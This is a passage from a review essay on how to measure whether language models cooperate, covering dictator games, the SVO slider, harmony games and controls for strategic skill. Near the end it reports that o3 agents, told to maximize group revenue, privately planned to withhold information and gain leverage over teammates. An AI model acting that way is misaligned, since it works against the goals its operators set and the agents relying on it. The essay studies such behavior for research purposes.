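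The capability controls also have problems. The analysis allows for noise in the game measures but treats benchmark scores as exact. Any noise in those scores leaves part of capability's influence uncontrolled, and other variables can pick it up. Some of the scores also look wrong. Qwen3.5 9B has 51% on MATH-500, below the 55% of Qwen3 0.6B, although it scores 82.5% on MMLU-Pro and the smaller model scores only 24.7%. In the April results, higher MMLU-Pro scores went with worse quality (−0.122) and completeness (−0.225). Kumar and colleagues plausibly attribute this to overlap between MMLU-Pro, model size and the game measures, but that much overlap would make the game coefficients hard to interpret too.

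A reanalysis of the existing data could address most of this. It would add random intercepts for models and model families, and would keep the report scores from influencing the estimates of game tendencies. It could also shuffle the game profiles among the models and refit the equation many times, to see how often mismatched profiles produce statistically significant results. Chance alone could make the six game measures look fairly predictive. With 41 models and five controls, six columns of random numbers would on average explain about 17% (6/35) of the variation between models that the controls leave unexplained. For screening, the most useful check is to leave out one family at a time and test whether adding game scores to benchmarks improves predictions of that family's reports.

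### Was the budget a test of cooperation?

Even a better regression would not show whether writing these reports required much cooperation. The shared budget was supposed to create a conflict by making each team's spending reduce what remained for the others. At the study's prices, however, a run with the median number of input and output tokens cost about $0.15, less than a third of the smallest budget. Only the two Qwen3.6 models averaged more than $0.50 per run. In the April analysis, a larger budget had no detectable effect on accuracy, quality or completeness. Some runs must have come close to the limit, but most teams could spend as much as they wanted and still leave enough for the others.

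The agents' conversations don't provide evidence of a cooperative disposition either. The October version counted cooperative and self-interested terms in the teams' discussions. After correction for multiple tests, models that played closer to the group's optimum in the games did not differ significantly from the others in any category of language. Teammates mostly interacted by passing documents along, and rarely messaged each other directly or asked for more work. A good report may have depended mainly on each agent's ability to analyze data and write.

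The games also require skill, especially weakest link and team production. If game scores did predict reports after a sound adjustment for MMLU-Pro, IFEval and MATH-500, this could be because they measure planning and coordination, which those benchmarks barely test. The scores would then be useful for screening and add information the benchmarks lack, but they wouldn't measure how much a model cares about its teammates.

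### Separating teamwork from solo ability

New data on what each model can do alone could help. One agent could write the same report with the same tools and data, and its score could serve as a control. Several studies of teamwork have made a similar comparison. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), models solved mazes alone and then with a copy of themselves, with each copy seeing only part of the map. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 Mini could both solve the mazes alone but had very different results in pairs. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared methods of training models to reason together and likewise found that the methods ranked differently by solo performance than by collaboration. One method averaged 0.524 alone, almost level with the best of the five baselines at 0.526, but produced the weakest collaborator overall.

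Subtracting a model's solo score from its team score would tend to make weak models look like good teammates. In *TeamBench* (2026), models with low solo scores often gained from working in a team (Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points), while stronger models gained little or did worse. Part of this pattern can arise by chance, since a model that was unlucky alone will probably do better on its next attempt. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses the solo score as a denominator, and bad luck in the solo attempt would inflate that ratio too.

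Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, instead scored 19 models only on tasks that each could solve alone. They also gave every model the same kinds of partners, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' teams a more capable model also had more capable teammates. The partners included a scripted teammate who created a problem, for instance by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a key fact. General capability still predicted much of the teamwork score, but models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points out of 100.

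Those 11 points don't measure disposition, because teamwork takes skill even when the underlying task does not. Some of the tests required a model to help without being asked. In a closer study of six models on these tests, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures, and when it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. In negotiations, the scoring counted giving in to a pushy teammate as a failure. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81% of runs, yet their deals achieved 95% of the best possible joint value. An accommodating model could therefore lose points for a trait that many people would call cooperative.

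A stronger test of Kumar and colleagues' conclusion would combine these designs. Each model would play the games, take a separate test of strategic skill, write a report alone and then join a team of fixed partners with a budget tight enough to force choices. Researchers could then test whether game behavior predicts what a model adds to the team, among models with similar skill and solo reports. They could also change how one model behaves in the games and see whether its teamwork changes. The theory-of-mind prompts come closest to such an experiment. They moved play toward the group's optimum by 0.038 and had no detectable effect on any report score, but the shift may have been too small to affect the scores even if cooperation does improve teamwork.

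## What do simple allocation tasks reveal about concern for others?

Results in games and teams depend partly on what other agents do, so an agent willing to cooperate can score badly because it predicts the others badly. In an *allocation task*, only one agent has a choice. It divides resources between itself and a passive recipient, who can neither refuse the division nor retaliate. Because its choice fixes both payoffs, the agent does not need to predict anyone's moves, work out an equilibrium, or plan for later rounds. A selfish agent keeps as much as it can. An agent that gives something away may care about the recipient, but it may also be following a rule about sharing or making a mistake.

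### The dictator game

The *dictator game* is the simplest allocation task. One player receives a sum of money, such as $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-study in which people gave away about 28% on average.

In the dictator game, the dictator gives up a dollar for every dollar the recipient gets, so an agent gives only if α, its weight on the other player's points, exceeds 1. Cooperating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma requires just an α above one half. An agent that gives nothing may therefore still care a good deal about others.

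A fixed α can't easily explain an even split either, since it would normally lead an agent to give nothing or everything. Economists often appeal to *inequality aversion* instead. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) defines it for a decision maker and a passive recipient roughly as follows:

utility = own payoff − envy × (amount the agent is behind) − guilt × (amount it is ahead).

If the agent has $10 and the recipient has nothing, passing on a dollar costs the agent $1 and reduces its lead by $2. Giving is worthwhile if the agent's guilt parameter is above one half, and the agent stops at $5 each, when it is no longer ahead.

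### The slider

*Social value orientation* is the weight someone puts on another person's outcomes relative to their own. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider, which measures this weight with six choices. In each, the agent chooses from a range of ways to divide points between itself and someone else. The table shows the two ends of each range, with the agent's points first.

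| Item | One end | Other end | Cost to the agent of one more point for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | None (the agent gains too) |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 0.43 |

The score is an angle:

SVO = arctan((mean to other − 50)/(mean to self − 50)).

Angles above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualist and anything lower as competitive. Suppose an agent's choices average 85 points for itself and 75 for the recipient. Subtracting 50 from each average gives a recipient-to-self ratio of 25/35 = 0.71 and an angle of about 36°, so the agent is prosocial. Averages of 90 and 60 give 10/40 = 0.25, or about 14°, so that agent is an individualist.

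The angle is a coarse measure of concern for others. An agent with a fixed α scores about 8° at any α from just above 0 to about 0.35, because only item 5 requires a small enough sacrifice for such weak concern to change its choice. It scores about 37° at any α from just above 0.5 to 0.9. Agents with α = 0.6 and α = 0.9 therefore get about the same score, but only the second would cooperate in the earlier prisoner's dilemma where giving up one point brings the partner only 1.2, since cooperating there requires an α above 0.83.

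An agent that dislikes inequality also scores about 37°. One that wants the largest total and doesn't mind who gets it can score anywhere from 37° to 53°, because every option in item 1 has the same total. The angle alone therefore can't always distinguish these two motives, so Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to do so.

### What language models give away

Early studies mostly classed language models as prosocial on this measure, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) found that GPT-3.5, when given a description of an altruistic or selfish person to play, could to some extent make choices that matched it, particularly in the dictator game.

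More recent dictator games have mostly produced even splits. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly departed from an even split in any setting. When other models departed from one, they tended to give away more than half, except Qwen 2.5 7B, which more often kept more than half. DeepSeek's long system prompt led several models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, to give more.

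Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, likewise found near-even splits in most of the open models they studied. They estimated the models' envy and guilt, and concluded that the models were more averse to inequality than people typically are.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46.4% of 100 units under a neutral prompt. This was close to the 49.1% it gave when told to be generous and well above the 22.1% it gave when told to be selfish.

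Giving can depend heavily on the recipient. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models could share 30 cents with a person whose views the experimenters described as either "Bayesian" or "egalitarian". Claude 3.7 Sonnet always gave the Bayesian nothing and the egalitarian 15 cents, matching the median human gifts. GPT-4o's median gift was 15 cents to both. An agent in an allocation task doesn't have to predict what the recipient will do, but it still has to judge what the recipient deserves.

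In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider to eight models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning switched off. One prompt told the model that it was a participant and should make the choice it most preferred. Another told it to predict, as an expert, what a participant would prefer. Most models' angles changed little between the two prompts, although they tended to be higher for predictions. GPT-5.4 was self-interested in its own choices but predicted that participants would be prosocial.

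### Dividing goods among several people

Calculation matters more when there are several recipients. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to distribute three to six indivisible goods, sometimes along with money. The recipients valued the goods differently, and each model answered every problem 100 times. People given the same problems in an earlier study often chose the division that made the recipients' gains most equal. The models rarely chose that division unless it had another attraction, such as leaving nobody preferring someone else's share.

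When GPT-4o and Claude could choose from a menu of divisions, however, they consistently favored the equal ones. The menu may have drawn their attention to equality, but it also meant they didn't have to search for an equal division themselves. Six goods can be divided among three people in 4,096 ways if some goods can go unused. Some of the models' apparent tolerance of inequality was therefore probably difficulty in finding an equal division.

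An unequal answer isn't always a failure. In one of the paper's examples, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25. An equal split would give each person a good worth 35 to them and throw the third away. But giving the first good to the first person and the other two to the second yields 45 and 65, which is better for both. These problems also measure a model's judgment of fairness more than its generosity, because in most of them the model has no stake.

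### Checking that skill is out of the picture

Even a one-line task requires a model to read the numbers. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tested this ability with a task that had no recipient. Four early OpenAI models chose how many tokens to accept in one version and how many to refuse in another. To earn the most, a model had to name the largest number in the first version and 0 in the second, so a model that habitually named large numbers, or small ones, would fail one version. The weakest model, text-ada-001, gave the best answer in 64% of its intelligible replies to the second version but in only 2 of 527 to the first.

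Only the strongest model, text-davinci-003, usually earned the most it could, in 92% of trials. It was also the most generous in the dictator game, with a median gift of about 30%, while the other three had medians of 1% or less. Text-ada-001 gave exactly one token in 95% of its choices, whatever the size of the pot. The prompt had asked for a number "between 1 and" the total, so the model was probably repeating the 1 rather than being selfish. Errors made the weaker models look selfish in this game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, errors have the opposite effect, because a selfish agent that makes a mistake cooperates and so looks generous.

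*Dominated options* provide another check. For example, a researcher can let the agent choose between 100 and 90 points for itself, with the recipient getting 50 either way. Any agent that values its own points should take the 100. Item 2 of the slider is a weaker check, because both players do better at (100, 50) than at (85, 15). Only an agent that wants to be ahead has reason to choose (85, 15), where its lead is 70 points instead of 50. A choice near the middle, such as (93, 33), is hard to explain except as a mistake.

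Reordering the options can expose a model that ignores their content. In the list that Saponara and colleagues used, a model that always answered "1" would score about 30° and count as prosocial, but with the options reversed it would score about 15° and count as individualistic. Random choices would give the agent about 80 and the recipient about 63 on average, which is a score of 23°, almost exactly on the boundary between the two categories. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* confirms that most random responses fall into one of these two categories.

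Reversing the options lowered the models' angles on average, as a bias toward early options would, although GPT-5.4's angle rose. All the average angles were between about 8° and 37°. Choosing at random or always answering "1" also gives an angle in that range, so a single angle there is weak evidence that a model has read the options, and even weaker evidence that it cares about the recipient. People's angles are more stable. When Murphy and colleagues retested 46 people a week later, the two sets of angles correlated at 0.92, and a later online study cited in *Test retest reliability of the SVO slider measure* found a correlation of 0.79 over the same interval.

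A third check is to rescale the amounts. If an agent has a fixed α, multiplying every amount by ten shouldn't change the share it gives. People give smaller shares of larger sums, so some change doesn't prove confusion. But in experiments by Einwiller and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave larger shares of larger sums. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the abbreviation gives no reason to share differently.

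*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used pots of $5 to $15, worded the task in several equivalent ways, and allowed only whole dollars. Odd pots are useful because they can't be split evenly, so the model has to decide who gets the extra dollar. Models in the study that reason before answering gave more when researchers induced sadness, although this changed none of the payoffs.

### Do the choices fit a utility function?

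The checks so far test for particular mistakes. A more general check is whether any stable set of preferences could explain all of an agent's choices.

Suppose an agent divides 100 points between itself and a recipient in each of two rounds. In the first, a point is worth 2 cents to the agent and 1 cent to the recipient, and the agent chooses 40 cents for itself and 80 for the recipient. In the second, the rates are swapped, and it chooses 80 cents for itself and 40 for the recipient. Each split would have taken only 80 points in the other round, so in both rounds the agent passed up the split it chose in the other, even though it could have had that split with 20 points left to increase the payoffs. No stable preference for larger payoffs explains both choices.

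Economists call the rule against such contradictions the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*. Choices that obey it are consistent with maximizing some utility function. The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how close an agent comes to obeying the rule, based on how much its budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. An index of 1 means perfect consistency, and the index in the example is 0.80.

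Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, had four models make 25 such choices with varying exchange rates and repeated the series 100 times per model. The average index was 0.999 for DeepSeek V3, 0.994 for both GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.968 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averages in comparable studies of people range from 0.860 to 0.967. Simulated agents that chose at random did significantly worse than all four models.

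Those scores came from asking one question at a time and letting the model name any division. Llama and Qwen became less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or choose from 21 fixed options. So a question's format can make answering it require skill, even when the underlying choice is simple.

But high consistency doesn't prove that a model understood the exchange rates. A model that ignored them and always put 50 points on each side would score a perfect 1, because its choices fit a utility function in which each side always receives half the budget. A model that always kept everything would also score 1. Researchers also need to check that the model's choices respond sensibly when each point it gives up provides more to the other side.

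Consistency also does not show whose preferences a model is expressing. Wang and colleagues found that assigning a model a persona, such as an occupation, changed its preferences in other games but not its consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating these tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

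Consistency in one kind of task also may not carry over to another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models that put dollar values on items on behalf of a person whose tastes they had read about. The models' answers about single items and about pairs of offers did not fit one set of dollar values.

### Other reasons for an even split

A model can pass all these checks and still share for reasons other than concern. It can't spend the points, so giving half of them away may not be a sacrifice. Johnson and Obradovich tried to provide real incentives by buying OpenAI tokens according to the models' answers, but it isn't clear why a model would want people to buy more of its services. Generosity with points may not predict how an agent treats its client's money, and the client probably wouldn't want the agent to give half of it away.

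Training may also have taught models to give the answer people consider appropriate. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how appropriate various gifts were in a dictator game. Giving nothing scored about −0.75, giving 5 units (an even split) scored 0.78, and giving 7 scored 0.37. A model that gives half may be reproducing this norm. Doing so reliably when it understood the options would still be a cooperative disposition in the sense used here, but the habit might not extend to tasks that don't look like sharing.

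A model's description of itself isn't enough alone to show how much concern it has for others. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at an average of 77.5% of the scale's range but chose the altruistic option in only 65.6% of forced choices. How strongly a model associated positive words with altruism didn't predict its choices.

Cook and colleagues found signs in models' written reasoning that the models recognized well-known economic games. When the researchers disguised the dictator game, for instance as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. The models may have shared more in the undisguised game because they recognized it, but concern for others could also explain the difference if the disguise hid that somebody would receive the second share. A better disguise would change the story while keeping it equally clear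 that another person benefits.

Experiments that change a model's internal activity offer some evidence that its giving is more than a response to one familiar game. Zhang and colleagues identified features inside Llama 3.1 8B that differed between its generous and selfish personas, then strengthened or weakened them under neutral prompts. Strengthening them increased giving in the dictator game and contributions in a public goods game, while weakening them reduced both. The model's answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed.

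Three puzzles are a weak test of whether skill stayed the same. Another result suggests that giving and reasoning overlap inside this model. Some of the features the researchers identified were more active in tasks that require multistep reasoning. Switching these to their selfish values lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, while switching features more active in quick, associative tasks lowered it by 1.0 point.

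An agent can be sincerely generous and still not cooperate when cooperation is risky. For example, an inequality-averse agent with a guilt parameter of 0.6 and no envy splits $10 evenly in the dictator game. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it prefers to cooperate if its partner does, because exploiting the partner is worth only 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2 to it, compared with 2 for cooperating. But it prefers to defect if its partner defects, so it cooperates only if it thinks its partner is more than 56% likely to cooperate. With an envy parameter of 0.5, that threshold rises to 76%, although the agent still splits the $10 evenly.

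Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar gap. Under neutral prompts, it gave away nearly half its money in the dictator game but invested only 16.4% in a trust game, where any return depends on the other player. Strengthening the generous pattern raised the investment to 43.2%. People's generosity also predicts their cooperation imperfectly. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, the correlation between slider angles and choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma was only 0.24.

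## How can strategic difficulty be held fixed while willingness is tested?

Allocation tasks measure concern by removing most of the strategy from a choice, so they reveal little about how an agent behaves when its payoff depends on what others do. A researcher can instead keep the strategy and hold *strategic difficulty* constant, meaning how much the agent must reason about payoffs, other players and later rounds to see what each option leads to. The researcher gives the same agent two versions of a task that are equally hard to understand, and changes only how much the agent gives up by cooperating or who benefits from it.

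The table shows how five invented agents would behave in three versions of a one-shot game. In the first two, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point, and its partner gains 2 points in one version and 0.1 in the other. In the third, cooperating helps the partner and also earns the agent more than defecting would.

| Agent | Gift of 2 | Gift of 0.1 | Cooperating also pays the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
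| Selfish, understands the payoffs | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Values its partner's points at 0.6 of its own, understands the payoffs | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the cooperative option without reading the payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads its partner's points as its own | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When tested only with a gift of 2, three of the agents have perfect cooperation scores. Only the one that really cares about its partner stops cooperating when the gift becomes nearly worthless.

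### When cooperation also pays the agent

The third version is a harmony game. De Melo and colleagues gave their models one that had the same format as their prisoner's dilemma and differed only in the payoffs for cooperating.

| The agent's points | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating, prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperating, harmony game | 8 | 7 |
| Defecting, either game | 7 | 3 |

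In both the harmony game and the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can find its dominant option by making two comparisons. A skilled agent should cooperate in the harmony game whether it is selfish or generous, so failing to cooperate there suggests a lack of skill. If an agent cooperates in the harmony game but defects in the prisoner's dilemma, it is less likely that it defected because it misread the payoffs.

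De Melo and colleagues found that the older models they tested cooperated only about 60% of the time in the harmony game, although every model had answered all the comprehension questions correctly. Claude 3.5 once defected on the mistaken assumption that this would guarantee at least 7 points, but it would have earned 3 if its partner also defected. After both players had defected, GPT-4o called defection "safer", which is reasonable in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the harmony game.

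Failing the test indicates confusion more reliably than passing it indicates skill. In this harmony game, both players always receive the same number of points (8, 7 or 3 each), so a model that mistakes its partner's payoffs for its own still chooses correctly. A model that cooperates out of habit also passes. The harmony game may also be easier than the prisoner's dilemma, despite having the same format. A model that looks for the largest number, the largest total or the friendlier option will cooperate in the harmony game. Those shortcuts can conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, where the largest number comes from defecting and the largest total from cooperating. De Melo and colleagues recommend harder tests, including games with several equilibria.

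An agent that understands a harmony game can still have a reason to defect if the game is repeated. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played with minimal reasoning, it defected once, after its partner had defected four times in a row. It did so to try to persuade its partner to cooperate, and acknowledged that it might get only 3 points. The defection was a real punishment because it would cut both players' payoffs from 7 to 3. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) notes that cooperation is dominant at least in one-shot harmony games, but that earlier studies found it could collapse under some learning processes. A one-shot harmony game is therefore a cleaner test of understanding.

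### Changing only the numbers

Researchers can also compare games that differ only in their payoffs. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) used one prompt format for the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a harmony game called Prisoner's Delight, and snowdrift, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Difficulty still varies between these games, because a selfish player must predict its partner's move in the stag hunt and snowdrift but not in the other two. Changing one number within a single game avoids this problem.

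The most informative number to change is the benefit to others. Suppose cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its partner *g*. In a one-shot game, a selfish agent that understands this defects whatever *g* is, while an agent that values its partner's points at α cooperates if

α × *g* > *c*.

Concern for the partner is only one possible reason for cooperation to rise with *g*. In a repeated game, a selfish agent whose partner plays grim trigger does better by cooperating when δ × *g* > *c*. In a one-shot game, a selfish agent might cooperate if it believes its partner reasons as it does. If it thinks its own cooperation raises the probability that its partner cooperates by *s*, cooperating looks worthwhile when *s* × *g* > *c*. Both conditions are easier to meet as *g* rises, so a test of concern should use a one-shot game and a partner whose choice the agent has no reason to expect to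 match its own.

Current models appear to reason about similarity. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partners in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, although the payoffs and the partner's potential benefit stayed the same. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely mentioned total welfare, so concern for the partner seems to explain little of this cooperation.

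Near-universal defection at the start also creates a floor effect. Cutting the gift cannot reduce a cooperation rate of zero, so a researcher would need to raise the gift or lower the cost until some models begin to cooperate.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) varied costs and benefits in repeated games. They compared seven families of open models at three stages of training: a base model trained to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Three copies of a model played the donation game, in which giving has a fixed cost and benefits the other two players. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but each volunteer bears a cost. The table shows average cooperation rates over 200 rounds when models could see up to the last 40.

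| Training stage | Donation, benefit 2.4 times the cost | Donation, benefit 1.1 times the cost | Volunteering, cost 0.125 of the benefit | Volunteering, cost 0.875 of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54% | 54% | 81% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 16% | 13% | 52% | 42% |
| Trained further | 12% | 9% | 46% | 34% |

In the donation game, base models gave about half the time whatever the benefit, which could reflect near-random choice. The trained models gave far less often, and their giving rate fell by only about 3 percentage points when the benefit fell by more than half. This small drop doesn't establish concern for others, because selfish players also had a reason to give at both benefit levels, and a stronger reason at the larger one. The prompt set the chance of another round at 99%, and mutual giving can be an equilibrium when that chance is above 42% for the larger benefit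 or 91% for the smaller one.

In this experiment, a model's earlier choices also affect its later ones. A model that starts by giving less has more defections in its history, which may lead it to keep giving less. Liu and colleagues addressed this in a separate test by showing different models the same record of past moves, although some models may still interpret that record better than others.

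People who don't respond to a change in payoffs aren't necessarily confused. Someone who follows a rule such as giving half can understand the payoffs and still ignore the change. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that people did not contribute significantly more when contributions brought larger returns. Their choices were not uniformly random, and excluding the 2.8% who reported not fully understanding the task did not change the results, though self-reports may miss some confusion.

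Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a useful control because it gives an agent with a fixed α no reason to choose differently. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) scaled payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 down to 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in one version of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that rescaling often changes real models' choices anyway. If rescaling changes a model's cooperation as much as a larger gift does, the model's response to the gift is poor evidence of concern.

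### When mistakes reduce cooperation

Mistakes raise a selfish player's contributions in a standard public goods game. Researchers can reverse this effect by making full contribution the best choice for both the individual and the group.

Comparing the two versions gives a rough estimate of how much errors affect contributions. Suppose an agent contributes 45% of its points in the standard game and 80% in the reversed one, where both selfish and generous agents should give everything. If errors cause the 20-point shortfall in the reversed game, and are equally common and equally large in both games, they would lead a selfish agent to contribute 20% in the standard game. The other 25 points need another explanation, such as concern for the group. Under the same assumptions, a selfish agent's two rates should add up to 100%, and a higher total suggests a willingness to give.

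Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* describes a reversed game that Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues ran with people. Players contributed more than in the standard game but still not everything, and they continued to see their group mates as competitors. The researchers concluded that people tend to avoid contributing either nothing or everything, which would look like generosity in the standard game.

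Competitiveness could also explain the shortfall. Suppose each contributed point returns 1.2 points to every member of the group. The contributor gains 0.2 while everyone else gains 1.2, so a player who wants to finish ahead has a reason to keep the point. This player would appear to make mistakes despite understanding the game. The harmony game used by de Melo and colleagues avoids this problem because neither player can get ahead of the other.

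Replacing human partners with computers keeps the payoff rules the same and removes the people who would benefit, but it can also change the difficulty. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that announcing the computers' contributions in advance may have made the incentives easier to see. If so, their experiment would underestimate confusion among people playing with other people. For AI agents, a better comparison would use scripted partners and announce their moves in both versions, but the points would go to somebody in only one.

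### Giving every agent the analysis

A researcher could work out the consequences of each choice and include them in every prompt, instead of choosing games of equal difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the prompt could explain that cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. If an agent cooperates less with this explanation, some of its earlier cooperation probably came from not seeing that it would lose a point. Disposition becomes a better explanation if the agent continues to cooperate.

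That conclusion depends on the agent using the explanation. Strømland and colleagues pointed out that people can pass a quiz and still misunderstand the game, as could the older models in de Melo and colleagues' study. One check is to provide the same kind of explanation in a harmony game. A model that still defects there is probably not using the explanation.

The wording can also affect what the agent tries to achieve. If a prompt explains only how to earn the most, the model may take this as advice and cooperate less. The explanation should therefore give the consequences for both players and avoid calling either choice correct. A control prompt of similar length, without the analysis, would show whether additional text alone changes the model's behavior.

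### Free help in a team of ten

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Advait Yadav, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tried to remove strategic difficulty almost entirely. Ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. Each agent started with its own set of the company's 100 pieces of information. Every agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces.

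A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit completed tasks without limit. Sending was free, and the sender kept its copy. Each completed task added $10,000 to the submitting agent's revenue, but every agent's prompt included instructions to maximize the whole group's revenue and to cooperate.

The best policy was simple. An agent asked for every missing piece, sent whatever others requested and submitted each task as soon as it was ready. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average. The researchers compared that average with the totals of eight models, each run five times in the main condition.

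They then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system handled requests, it asked for every missing piece and the agents decided whether to send it. Low output in this condition was meant to show unwillingness to help, since no agent could fail by forgetting to ask. When the system handled replies, it truthfully answered every request. Agents still had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so low output would suggest a lack of competence. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the benchmark.

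| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

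OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly when nothing was automated, apparently for opposite reasons. When the system answered requests on o3's behalf, o3 came close to the benchmark, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. Automating o3's own requests didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the benchmark when the system made its requests, but not when it had to make them itself. Claude Sonnet 4 shared readily and lost a little more through incomplete requests or submissions.

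The agents' private reasoning supports the diagnosis of o3. In 39.3% of entries, o3 agents explicitly planned to withhold information, gain leverage or put their own tasks first, while no entries from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 contained such plans. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything.

The researchers conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, but they tested only eight models, so the weak correlation they found between Chatbot Arena ratings and completed tasks is too uncertain to show that the two are independent. The results from the two automated conditions address the question more directly, but the correlation between them across the models is just as uncertain, at −0.17 with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.78 to 0.60.

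### Did automation isolate willingness?

The results for o3-mini are hard to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation. When nothing was automated, it answered 94.6% of requests and its teams completed about 103 tasks, but when the system took over asking, they completed only about 35. If automation had only removed a chance to make mistakes, output should have stayed the same or risen.

Automating the requests seems to have changed the task. Every round, the system requested each missing piece from its listed holders. The total number of messages in o3-mini's teams rose from about 450 to 820, as estimated by multiplying tasks by messages per task. o3-mini's response rate fell to 76.5%, and the share of ready tasks that it submitted fell from 95.4% to 60.7%. Its failure to submit its own ready tasks suggests overload or trouble with the new format more than unwillingness to help. Language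 about withholding or leverage appeared in only 0.1% of o3-mini's private reasoning, even though its teams averaged just 27 tasks in the runs used for that analysis.

GPT-5 Mini had a similar problem: when requests were automated, it answered a larger share of them (65.0%, up from 45.4%) but completed half as many tasks. Even o3 submitted only 42.6% of its ready tasks with automated requests, compared with all of them when replies were automated. Automating requests therefore doesn't isolate willingness, because agents still have to submit tasks while handling a full inbox.

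Output also exaggerates differences in willingness. When requests were automated, o3 answered 61.7% of them. If each answer were independent, an agent missing four pieces would receive all four on the first try only about 14% of the time. Agents could ask again, but a team whose members usually help each other could still finish few tasks.

The response rates are less reliable than the task counts. For what appear to be the same runs, the paper gives o3-mini a rate of 94.6% in one place and 70.5% in another, and gives GPT-4.1 Mini 77.0% and 15.8%. Every model and the benchmark program also have rates in teams of 20 agents that are 85% of their rates in teams of ten, after rounding. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. The drop in o3-mini's output is enough reason to doubt the automation without relying on these rates.

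### Protocols and bonuses

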